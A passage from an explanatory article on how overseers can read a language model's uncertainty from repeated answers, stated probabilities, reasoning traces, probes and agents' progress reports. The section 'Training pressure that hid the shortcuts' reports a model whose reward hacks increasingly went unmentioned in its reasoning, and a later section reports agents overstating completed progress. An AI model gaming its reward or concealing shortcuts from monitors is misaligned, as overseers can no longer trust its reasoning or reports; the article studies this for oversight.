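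### Why one study found entrenchment and the other overreaction

Measurement noise does not explain the gap between the two studies, and correcting for it would widen the gap. He et al. did not make this correction, and independent noise lowers the Martingale Score, so it would have hidden some entrenchment. Their judge's figures correlated at about 0.77 with those of other judge models. If all of this disagreement were independent noise at each step, a rational reasoner would score about −0.23. The positive scores therefore suggest either very strong entrenchment or, more plausibly, judges whose errors persist from step to step and mostly cancel when changes are calculated.

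The studies share no models, and the biochemical study used more recent ones. He and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, was less prone to entrenchment than the other models. More training of this kind might reduce entrenchment, but it would not obviously produce overreaction.

The arrival of new data is a more likely cause. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they have strong prior knowledge and no data, and overreact when they have little prior knowledge and weak data. In their tasks, the models had strong prior knowledge and saw a few results from a very large set of possibilities, and they overreacted. They also overreacted when the task was disguised so that their chemical knowledge was useless, so the data seem to matter more than the strength of the prior. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people also overreact to weak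 evidence.

The same model could show both entrenchment and overreaction, because the studies measured changes over different intervals. Akke and colleagues compared beliefs from one batch of results to the next, while He and colleagues compared them from one reasoning step to the next. Suppose three good results with one ligand justify a 50% belief that it is the best, but the model reasons itself up to 80% before the next batch arrives. The new results will on average pull the belief back down. A tester would then find entrenchment within the round and overreaction between rounds. To check this, a tester could record a single model's beliefs after every paragraph of reasoning and every batch of results, using a judge that sees only the text written so far.

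## Language models that can state a distribution but not sample from it

An overseer can estimate how sure a language model is by running it 20 times and counting the answers, but only if each run is a fresh sample from the model's belief. For many language models the runs are not such samples, so getting the same diagnosis in 14 of the 20 runs doesn't show that the model considers it 70% likely.

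Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and repeated the request in 200 separate calls. The model answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. The model used the stated probabilities, but it chose the more probable option each time instead of sampling.

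GPT-4o's probabilities favored A by more than two million to one, so the problem was not in the random draw that turns those probabilities into words. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

Across five tasks of this kind, the mean total variation distance between GPT-4o's answers and the requested distribution was 0.52. The distance would be 0.54 for a model that gave the same most probable answer every time, and about 0.04 for a perfect sampler with 200 draws. When GPT-4o instead wrote out the probabilities in one call and software drew from them, the distance was 0.03.

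Reasoning before each answer helped little. One prompt had GPT-4o invent a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose. In the 70/30 task, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, all below the 0.7 cutoff, so it always answered A.

GPT-4o also did well when it wrote a list of 20 draws in a single call, but the order was nearly the same in every list. For a fair coin, it mostly alternated heads and tails. The list is therefore another way of stating the distribution. When asked for a list of only one draw, GPT-4o did as badly as before.

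Because these prompts contain the target distribution, a model can describe it partly by copying. A survey test by Jang and colleagues avoids this problem. GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center in the role of 100 simulated people. The distance between the pooled answers and those of Pew's real respondents was 0.46. Asking for the distribution of answers in a single call reduced the distance to 0.22. Matching the simulated people to each question's actual respondents did not help.

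### The effect of post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three post-trained models with their base versions. The mean distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B after post-training. The base models were not good samplers either, and the post-trained Llama model did better than its base on the 70/30 task.

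OLMo-2's developers released the model from every training stage, and the distance grew with each stage. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code scored 0.17, slightly less than its base model.

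Only the base models saw worked examples in the prompt, which confounds their comparison with the tuned models. Jang and colleagues therefore also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model in steps, keeping the prompt the same. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 when they scaled the change up by a quarter.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Jang and colleagues repeated the five tasks on several newer models.

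| Model | Mean distance, one draw per call | Mean distance, list of 20 in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | below 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 did best, producing 59 different numbers in 200 calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Newer models have replaced even GPT-5.4, so these figures don't measure the gap in the best current systems.

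### Reading agreement among repeated answers

Suppose a model assigns 55% probability to one diagnosis and 45% to another. If it always outputs its best guess, all 20 runs will give the first diagnosis, just as they would if the probability were 99%. Unanimous answers are therefore strong evidence that the model isn't drawing a fresh sample from a 55% belief on each run, but they don't show how confident it is.

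Agreement among repeated answers can be informative. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests of activation oracles, agreement among 20 answers separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did. An overseer has to use past outcomes to work out what a given level of agreement means for a particular model and type of question.

Varying the prompt can recover some of the hidden uncertainty. In the survey test, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the question from call to call, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no such effect. For Qwen3-8B, shuffling and rewording also reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model wrote out when asked, from 0.51 to 0.29. But some of the added variety may come from sensitivity to option order rather than doubt about the answer.

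### Verbalized rejection sampling

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) improved a language model's sampling without retraining it, by adapting a standard statistical method called rejection sampling. In a sampling task, the model might be asked to produce a 1 with probability 70% and a 0 otherwise.

1. An ordinary program flips a fair coin to propose a 1 or a 0.
2. A prompt tells the language model the target probabilities, the coin's probabilities and the proposed value, and asks whether to accept it.
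3. If the model accepts, the program keeps the value. If not, it flips again.

The correct rule is to accept every 1 and to accept a 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Out of 100 flips, this keeps about 50 ones and 21 zeros, so ones make up the required 70% of the accepted flips.

The model still has to choose randomly which zeros to accept, and it will probably do this badly, but the error affects the result less here. If the model accepts 60% of the zeros instead of 43%, the final share of ones is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, instead of 70%. An error of 17 percentage points in the acceptance rate therefore produces an error of only 7.5 points in the result, because the coin supplies much of the randomness and the ones need no random choice by the model. This advantage almost disappears for targets near 0 or 100%.

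Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities with 100 samples each. For Llama-3.1-70B, their method reduced the average error from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. A perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.03. The method also improved the three other models they tested.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the gain. When the proposed value was always 1, so that the coin added no randomness, Llama's error was still only 0.12. Llama usually wrote the wrong formula for the acceptance probability in its reasoning, and its error rose to 0.18 when the researchers had it use the correct one, so the wording did not help by improving the model's arithmetic.

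Anyone who can supply a coin flip can instead have the model write out the distribution and use software to sample from it. This is simpler, but it works only if the written probabilities are right.

### Training a model to sample what it states

A small model's written probabilities can be badly wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct correctly named the family and parameters of a distribution at least 90% of the time for five of six common families. But the probabilities it wrote for individual outcomes were about as inaccurate as its draws. When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%, and repeated answers from it would not show which side is more likely.

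They retrained the model with a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. But only the group as a whole can match a distribution, and if every answer receives the group's score, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

Their solution, the *witness advantage*, gives each answer x its own score:

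2 × (target probability of x − share of the other answers equal to x).

Suppose the target is 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and a group of six contains three a's, one b, one c and one invalid answer.

| Answer | Target | Share of the other five | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (three times) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.33 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.13 |
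| invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

Training on this group makes b and c more likely and the invalid answer less likely. Arabi and colleagues prove that, on average, such updates move the model's probabilities toward the target. Subtracting the group average slightly biases the model toward fewer outcomes, but with groups of 64 this shifts the ideal result by a total variation distance of at most 0.016.

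A more obvious approach is to generate several groups of answers and reward the groups that come closest to the target distribution. Arabi and colleagues prove that this can favor omitting rare outcomes. In their example, one common outcome has a probability of 90%, and 64 rare ones share the remaining 10%. With groups of 64 draws, a model that never produces a rare outcome is always exactly 0.1 from the target, while a perfect sampler does worse, averaging 0.1056. The perfect sampler's groups contain about six rare outcomes each, and every rare outcome that appears makes up at least 1/64 of its group, which is at least ten times its correct share. A model trained this way could learn never to show an unlikely failure, even though the correct distribution includes it.

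After training with the witness advantage, the model's probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 68% to 4%. Arabi and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's samples and the target distribution, and subtracted the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. On five families of distributions absent from training, the median of this excess fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Supervised training on the correct probabilities reached 0.41, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58% to 48%, while the witness advantage left that score almost unchanged.

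A separate experiment trained the model on urn draws and on survey answers from different countries. The excess fell by 56% to 69% even on test prompts that did not state the probabilities, so the model had learned more than how to follow numbers in the prompt.

### Whether a stated probability explains the model's decisions

A model's stated distribution may have little relation to how it acts, even if its draws match that distribution. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared stated probabilities with actions in medical diagnosis. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and required it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

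If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should include everything the model has inferred about the patient's condition. Once we know the probability, the decision should not help us predict who is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The decisions then contain information about who is ill that the stated 30% left out.

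A higher stated probability should also shift the model's choices consistently toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Neither test requires knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information missing from the stated probability. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the true condition by only 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices clearly moved in the right direction with the stated probability in nine combinations, and clearly violated this requirement in only one.

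Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not recover the missing information, because changing every 30% to 40% cannot separate patients who all received the same number.

Some of these failures may be harmless because the stated probability is imprecise rather than misleading. If a model rounds its probability or states it with random error, its decision is a second reading of the same belief and will add some information.

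Passing the tests would not prove that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough model could misreport its belief and still pass. They describe passing as a failure to disprove the report.

### Whether stated probabilities fit together

A set of beliefs should also obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 70% to "the claim is supported" and 60% to "the claim is not supported". Someone who used those probabilities as prices for two bets, one on each statement and each returning $1 if it wins, would pay $1.30 for a certain return of $1. Checking these rules doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an overseer can do it before any outcome is known.

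Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two models on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. The models were Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. For Qwen, they used both the probabilities it wrote out and the probability it gave to "yes" or "no" as the first word of its reply.

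| Source of the probability | Average departure from 1 for a statement plus its negation | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.06 | 1 of 480 pairs | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, written out | 0.12 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.29 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |

The two Qwen readings come from the same model but lean in opposite directions, so an overseer's conclusions could depend on which one the display used. Jev's remaining error was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. When asked about the three labels separately, Jev also gave them probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average.

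Some of these errors may reflect sensitivity to wording. Jev's answers differed by 0.06 on average between "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here. Results also vary between models. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

A display that always gave each label a probability of one third would pass all of these tests without being informative, like the fixed 50% screen for the faulty machine.

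### Words, answers and events in the world

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) gives a reason the two readings of one model can disagree. It distinguishes three quantities that people often treat as the same. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

The probability that "heads" is the next word in a text may be well above 60%, because writers mention heads more often than tails. Similarly, Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models associate bananas with green too often, presumably because writers rarely bother to say that a banana is yellow.

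The probability that a model answers "heads" when asked to predict the toss depends on what its training rewarded. As with the faulty machine, a best guess is right more often than a sample, so a model trained to be right should answer "heads" 100% of the time.

Wagner and Abend argue that, unless developers train a separate estimator, the sound way to get a probability from a language model, such as a 60% chance that a coin will land heads, is to have the model state it in its answer.

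On this account, a model trained to answer questions should collapse onto one answer. This becomes an error when the prompt asks for a random draw, as in Jang and colleagues' tests, or when an overseer reads the probability of an answer as the probability of an event. The argument also applies to some belief-updating experiments, such as Zhang, Yang and Wang's, which read predictions for dice from token probabilities. In their instruction-tuned models, those probabilities may partly reflect a choice of answer.

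Wagner and Abend show that a stated probability is the right kind of quantity, but not that its value is accurate. Arabi and colleagues' small model wrote out probabilities that were far from correct, and the models in the diagnosis tests left out information that their decisions revealed. Token probabilities are still the better guide for an overseer who wants to predict what the model will write next.

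## Reasoning traces: one written path among those the model could have taken

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. A finished reasoning trace is therefore a single sample from the traces the model could have written. Its opening sentence may have been one of several likely ones, but everything after it builds on that sentence, and the reader never sees the alternatives.

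Suppose a model has two ways to solve a word problem, and its answer is always 18 or 12. In 60% of runs it starts with method A, which leads to 18 nine times out of ten. In the other 40% it starts with method B, which leads to 18 only one time in five. Before the model has written anything, the probability that it will answer 18 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. A reader who sees a fluent solution by method A can't tell from the text how likely the model was to use method B and answer 12.

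### Three ways to recover the belief behind a partial trace

To get a forced answer, a tester cuts the reasoning off, adds the marker that normally ends it, and makes the model reply at once. If the question has a short list of possible answers, the tester can read the model's probability for each one directly. This takes little compute and shows what the model would say based on the reasoning so far. But it also makes the model answer from half-finished reasoning, which it rarely does on its own. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that in smaller models a probe's predictions of the final answer improved during the reasoning, while forced answers stayed about as inaccurate. They suspect that the artificial prompt is part of the reason.

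To resample continuations, a tester keeps the partial reasoning and has the model finish it many times. The share of continuations that end in each answer estimates how likely the model is to end up there, including the effect of anything it would work out on the way. If the tester uses the same decoding rule as the original run (temperature and cutoff for unlikely tokens), the model's situation does not change. The method takes computing time, and the estimate is somewhat noisy because the number of continuations is limited.

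A probe reads the activations while the model writes, without disturbing the run. It can be trained to predict which answer the model will finally give or whether that answer will be right. A probe of the first kind, if trained with a proper scoring rule, estimates the same probabilities as resampled continuations, using a tiny fraction of the compute. As with the small transformers, a probe's failure is little evidence that the information is missing from the activations. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance, while probes that combined the activations of all the tokens so far worked well.

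These methods can give very different results at the same point in a reasoning trace. When Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted errors, most forced answers became wrong, but hardly any final answers did.

### Answer-distribution trajectories

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) resamples along a whole trace. Let pₖ(a) be the probability that the model will finally answer a if it continues from the first k tokens of its reasoning. The *answer-distribution trajectory* is the sequence p₀, p₁, p₂, …, from before the first token to the end of the reasoning. In the word problem, p₀(18) is 62%. Once the model has chosen a method, the probability of answering 18 becomes 90% or 20%, depending on the method.

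The researchers tested sixteen open models, with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on two sets of arithmetic word problems, a set of competition algebra problems and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each model wrote one trace of up to 600 tokens per question. At every sixteenth token, the researchers generated 16 continuations and counted the answers. A 600-token trace requires 624 continuations, or roughly 185,000 tokens, so the method takes far too much compute for routine monitoring.

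Many researchers track a model's uncertainty during reasoning by its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers. Entropy loses information that the trajectory contains, because it doesn't show which answer is most likely. A display of entropy would look the same for a model that is 90% likely to answer 18 and one that is 90% likely to answer 12. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared traces that different models had written for the same question and found that, even when the entropy followed a similar course, the traces could differ in which answer was leading and whether it was correct.

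Models that did well on a benchmark tended to settle on an answer early. The quarter of model-benchmark pairs with the highest accuracy for their benchmark got 79% of answers right. On average, they had fewer answers in contention and changed their leading answer less often. The quarter with the shortest traces, which averaged 56 tokens, kept more answers in contention and got only 19% right. These are correlations, and models may settle early simply because the problems are easy for them.

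Instruction tuning also narrowed the range of answers and made the model commit to one earlier, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that repeated outputs became much less varied after post-training. Raising the temperature had the opposite effect.

For every measure, about half or more of the variation was between traces from the same model on the same benchmark. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that a model has no single characteristic way of reasoning on a given task. But each model wrote only one trace per question, so this figure combines randomness in sampling with differences in difficulty between questions.

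Sampling noise adds to the variation. If two answers stay equally likely throughout, 16 new continuations at each checkpoint will often produce a different leader. Because this study counts a tie as a separate result, the recorded leader would change at 64% of checkpoints in that case.

### A martingale by construction

Resampled continuations have a property that makes one of the earlier tests useless as evidence of calibration. To continue from the first k tokens, the model must first draw token k + 1 and then continue from there. If x stands for that next token, then

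pₖ(a) = Σ P(x | first k tokens) × pₖ₊₁(a | first k tokens, then x).

The right-hand side is the expected value of the next probability, so the expected next belief equals the present one. This is the martingale property. In the word problem, the model moves from 62% to 90% in 60% of runs and to 20% in the rest, which averages to 62%. The property holds for every language model because the model generates the continuations by the same rule as the original trace.

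The martingale property holds even if the model is wrong about the world. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in 90% of runs when asked for the capital of Australia. Its probability of answering "Sydney" starts at 90%, reaches 100% in nine traces out of ten, and has no predictable drift. The capital is Canberra, so a display of this probability would pass the martingale test while being almost always wrong.

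The same probabilities are also perfectly calibrated as forecasts of the model's own answer. Among partial traces from which 70% of continuations would end in "18", the original trace ends in "18" about 70% of the time, because it is one more draw from the same distribution. A weather ensemble would also pass the rank test if the "weather" came from another run of the same model. The tester has to compare the answers with the facts to learn whether they are right.

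A failed martingale test still points to a fault in the measurement. Suppose the model writes its trace at a temperature of 0.1, but the tester generates the continuations at 1.0. The model then chooses method A in 98% of traces instead of 60%. The measured probability of "18" therefore rises from 62% to about 89% on average, which looks like belief entrenchment but comes entirely from the temperature mismatch. Giving each continuation a new token limit could have a similar effect, because some would finish where the original run would have been cut off.

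The martingale property also means that the benefit of reasoning doesn't appear as a rise in the average trajectory, because p₀ already includes all the reasoning the model has yet to write. If a model gets 62% of a set of problems right, its continuations will on average be right 62% of the time from every point in its traces, including the start.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a trace an "escape" if the correct answer leads at the start but not at the end, and they treat escapes as informative about *overthinking*, in which further reasoning makes an answer worse. But if 18 is the correct answer in the word problem, it leads at the start with 62%, and 38% of traces will still end in the wrong answer. Taking a vote over many complete runs would have secured the correct answer. Stopping the model at the start would not have, because the 62% came from continuations that included the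 reasoning.

If a model is forced to answer partway through a problem, its accuracy can rise predictably as it does more of the work, so a drift in these answers is poor evidence of irrational updating.

The test of total movement needs a correction for the number of continuations. With N continuations, the estimated probability has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, and independent errors at two successive checkpoints add twice that to the expected squared change. With 20 continuations at a belief of 50%, counting noise alone adds

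2 × 0.25/20 = 0.025

per step, so ten steps produce as much movement as a correct forecast that starts at 50% should show in total. With 16 continuations at each checkpoint of a 600-token trace, the noise would add up to about 1.2, nearly five times that total. The tester knows N, so this noise is easier to subtract than a judge's errors.

### Answers that are predictable from the start

Boppana and colleagues compared what a trace reveals with what the model could already answer. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions were multiple choice with four options and came from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

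At each point in a trace, the study used a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor to predict the model's final choice. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the reasoning so far and could decline to name an option. The study counts a prediction as accurate if it matches the model's final choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

On the general knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, because the model keeps weighing options in its text after the answer is predictable. In one case, the probe assigned one option a probability of over 90% from the first step, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

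On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations do.

| Model | Gap on general knowledge | Gap on graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
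| GPT-OSS | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Part of the early gap may have arisen because the monitor could decline to guess. It was instructed to report whether the text had settled on an answer and could reply "N/A", while the probe always had to give probabilities. Requiring the monitor to guess might have narrowed the gap somewhat, especially on questions it could answer itself.

Model size also mattered. On the general knowledge questions, the accuracy of a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. A small model can therefore need reasoning text that would be largely redundant for a big one.

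Words such as "wait" or an abrupt change of approach are fairly weak evidence of real uncertainty in any one trace. Boppana and colleagues labeled such steps in R1's general knowledge traces. These steps made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 4.5% in the other traces. The researchers take this difference as evidence that the changes of direction are genuine. But 59% of the traces in their sample were not consistently confident, and finding such a change at a randomly chosen step raises the probability that a trace is one of these only to about 76%.

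The timing of these steps was an even poorer guide. In R1's general knowledge traces, written reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence. The pattern did not hold on the science questions, and for GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on the window length and on how big a shift had to be to count as large.

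A display of the probe's confidence would often be more useful than the text. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on general knowledge questions, they kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. But the researchers trained the probe to predict the model's final choice, so a reading of 95% for option B means that the model will probably choose B, not that B has a 95% chance of being correct.

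### When the answer last changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. Their main figures are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks.

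| Task | Questions | Answer changed at least once | Changed after smoothing | Tokens after the last change (smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 41% | 33% | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 500 | 81% | 77% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 47% | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 856 |

Smoothing ignores any new answer that does not last for several sentences. On problems with numeric answers, most answers changed during the reasoning, so "decide early" describes that task poorly. The tool-choice task lowers the average because the model almost always picked the same tool with or without reasoning. The token counts appear to cover only questions where the answer changed. If so, the figure for tools comes from about a dozen traces.

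A model's belief can also change while its answer stays the same. For multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer. A model whose confidence in option C rose from 30% to 99% would therefore count as having decided at the start if C led throughout.

Across models and tasks, roughly half of the reasoning tokens came after the model last changed its answer. Datta and colleagues interpret this as redundant reasoning, but a process that uses all the evidence could produce the same figure. In Clayton's example of an election that starts tied and follows a random walk, the last change of leader comes halfway through on average, even though every vote counts.

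Their early-stopping experiment is better evidence of redundancy. They trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer already matched the final one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe was confident enough. This saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. The probe used only the reasoning so far, whereas an observer can identify the last change of answer only after the trace ends.

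### Forecasts that reasoning hardly changes

News forecasting tests a model on questions whose outcomes are unknown when it answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a pair of language models trained to predict events from news articles. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, answered each question ten times with reasoning and ten times without.

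The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test set, and it barely changed the model's average stated confidence.

The disagreement on the other 33% of questions does not necessarily come from the reasoning, because repeated runs with reasoning also disagree with each other. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose. The researchers do not give this figure for the larger model, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch is ordinary variation between runs.

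After the model wrote out its reasoning, the token probability of its leading answer rose on two thirds of questions, though its stated confidence hardly changed. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in only 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%. The rise therefore seems to come mostly from the model committing to its own text, much as a diffusion preview sharpens without new evidence. An overseer who took the higher token probability as a sign of better knowledge would often be misled.

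Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out right, which depends on the world and not just on the model's next words. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% came true only 70% of the time. But the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, so using past results to adjust the stated confidence might have achieved much of the same improvement.

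The written reasoning often did not reflect what had influenced a forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time and averaged the stated probability over three runs. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the forecast changed by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of those 107 cases.

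Some of these hidden influences may be sampling noise. If the articles had no effect and a forecast's standard deviation from run to run were 6.6 percentage points, two averages of three runs would still differ by more than 5 points in 35% of comparisons. The experiment found the same share. The probe might also follow such random changes, because it reads activations from the same model.

The model reasoned much more openly when given a false article. On 81% of 489 questions, it accepted the article's claim and cited the article. It accepted the claim without mentioning the article on only 12 questions.

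### Training pressure that hid the shortcuts

The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Training can also directly break the link between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. Google found an example in a small training run that put pressure on that reasoning. Some of the model's solutions were *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

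Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

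Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Both were small experiments outside the development of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems. Resampling the reasoning would not have helped the overseer, because every new trace would come from the same retrained model, but the increase in hacking was visible in the solutions.

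## Agents that report their chance of success while they work

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can run the final tests. A developer can have the agent show, at each step, its probability of finishing the task correctly. Like the election needle, this display concerns one fixed event. But an agent may attempt thousands of tasks, so its testers get far more outcomes than election forecasters do. It is still hard to work out how much those outcomes prove.

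### What agents report without special training

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding models 100 software tasks and had a second instance of each model estimate the chance of success. When the second instance of Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the first's finished work, its average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the work was correct.

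They also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%. Since 27% of the attempts succeeded, calibrated estimates would have averaged 27% at every checkpoint. The average estimates for successful and failed attempts also stayed within 5 points of each other, so an overseer who stopped attempts when the estimate fell would have stopped those that would have succeeded about as often as those that would have failed.

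Newer models are overconfident too. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on tasks in simulated homes and offices. Before each action, the model reported which parts of the task were complete, which would be complete at the end, and how confident it was in each answer. In about half the runs, the simulator disrupted at least one action without an error message, for example by making the agent drop an object.

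Late in the runs, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and their confidence in the final result rose on average after such a report. In one run, a DeepSeek model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

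### Many reports, one outcome

A tester can score every report against the attempt's final outcome with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. But all the reports in one attempt share that outcome, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent reports would. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, reports 20 times per attempt and succeeds in 20% of attempts. If a tester treats the 10,000 reports as independent, the calculated standard error of the success rate is 0.4 percentage points. Because there are only 500 outcomes, the actual standard error is at least 1.8 points. If the task alone determines whether an attempt succeeds, there are in effect only 100 independent outcomes, and the standard error is 4 points.

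The tester can estimate the uncertainty in the score by resampling whole tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and include every attempt and report that belongs to each. They then recompute the score, and repeat the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores is a confidence interval that allows for dependence between reports and between attempts at the same task. To compare two displays, the tester uses the same resampled tasks for both. The betting tests from the weather section need their correction for late outcomes here, because every bet within an attempt stays open until the attempt ends.

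Because attempts end at different times, pooling their reports can make a miscalibrated display look calibrated. Suppose an AI reports its chance of success once per step in each of 100 attempts. Ten attempts succeed after 5 steps, ten succeed after 10, and the other 80 fail at a limit of 30 steps. For attempts still running, the chance of success is 20% during the first five steps, 11% during the next five and zero after that. Only 5.9% of the reports come from successful attempts, so a display fixed at 5.9% looks calibrated when the reports are pooled, although it is wrong at every step. Scoring each step separately, using only the attempts still running, exposes the error.

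Yang and colleagues give every task the same total weight and divide that weight equally among the task's reports. This prevents long failed runs from dominating the average. The average still mixes early and late steps, so they also give results for each stage of a run.

### Easy tasks can make a display look informed

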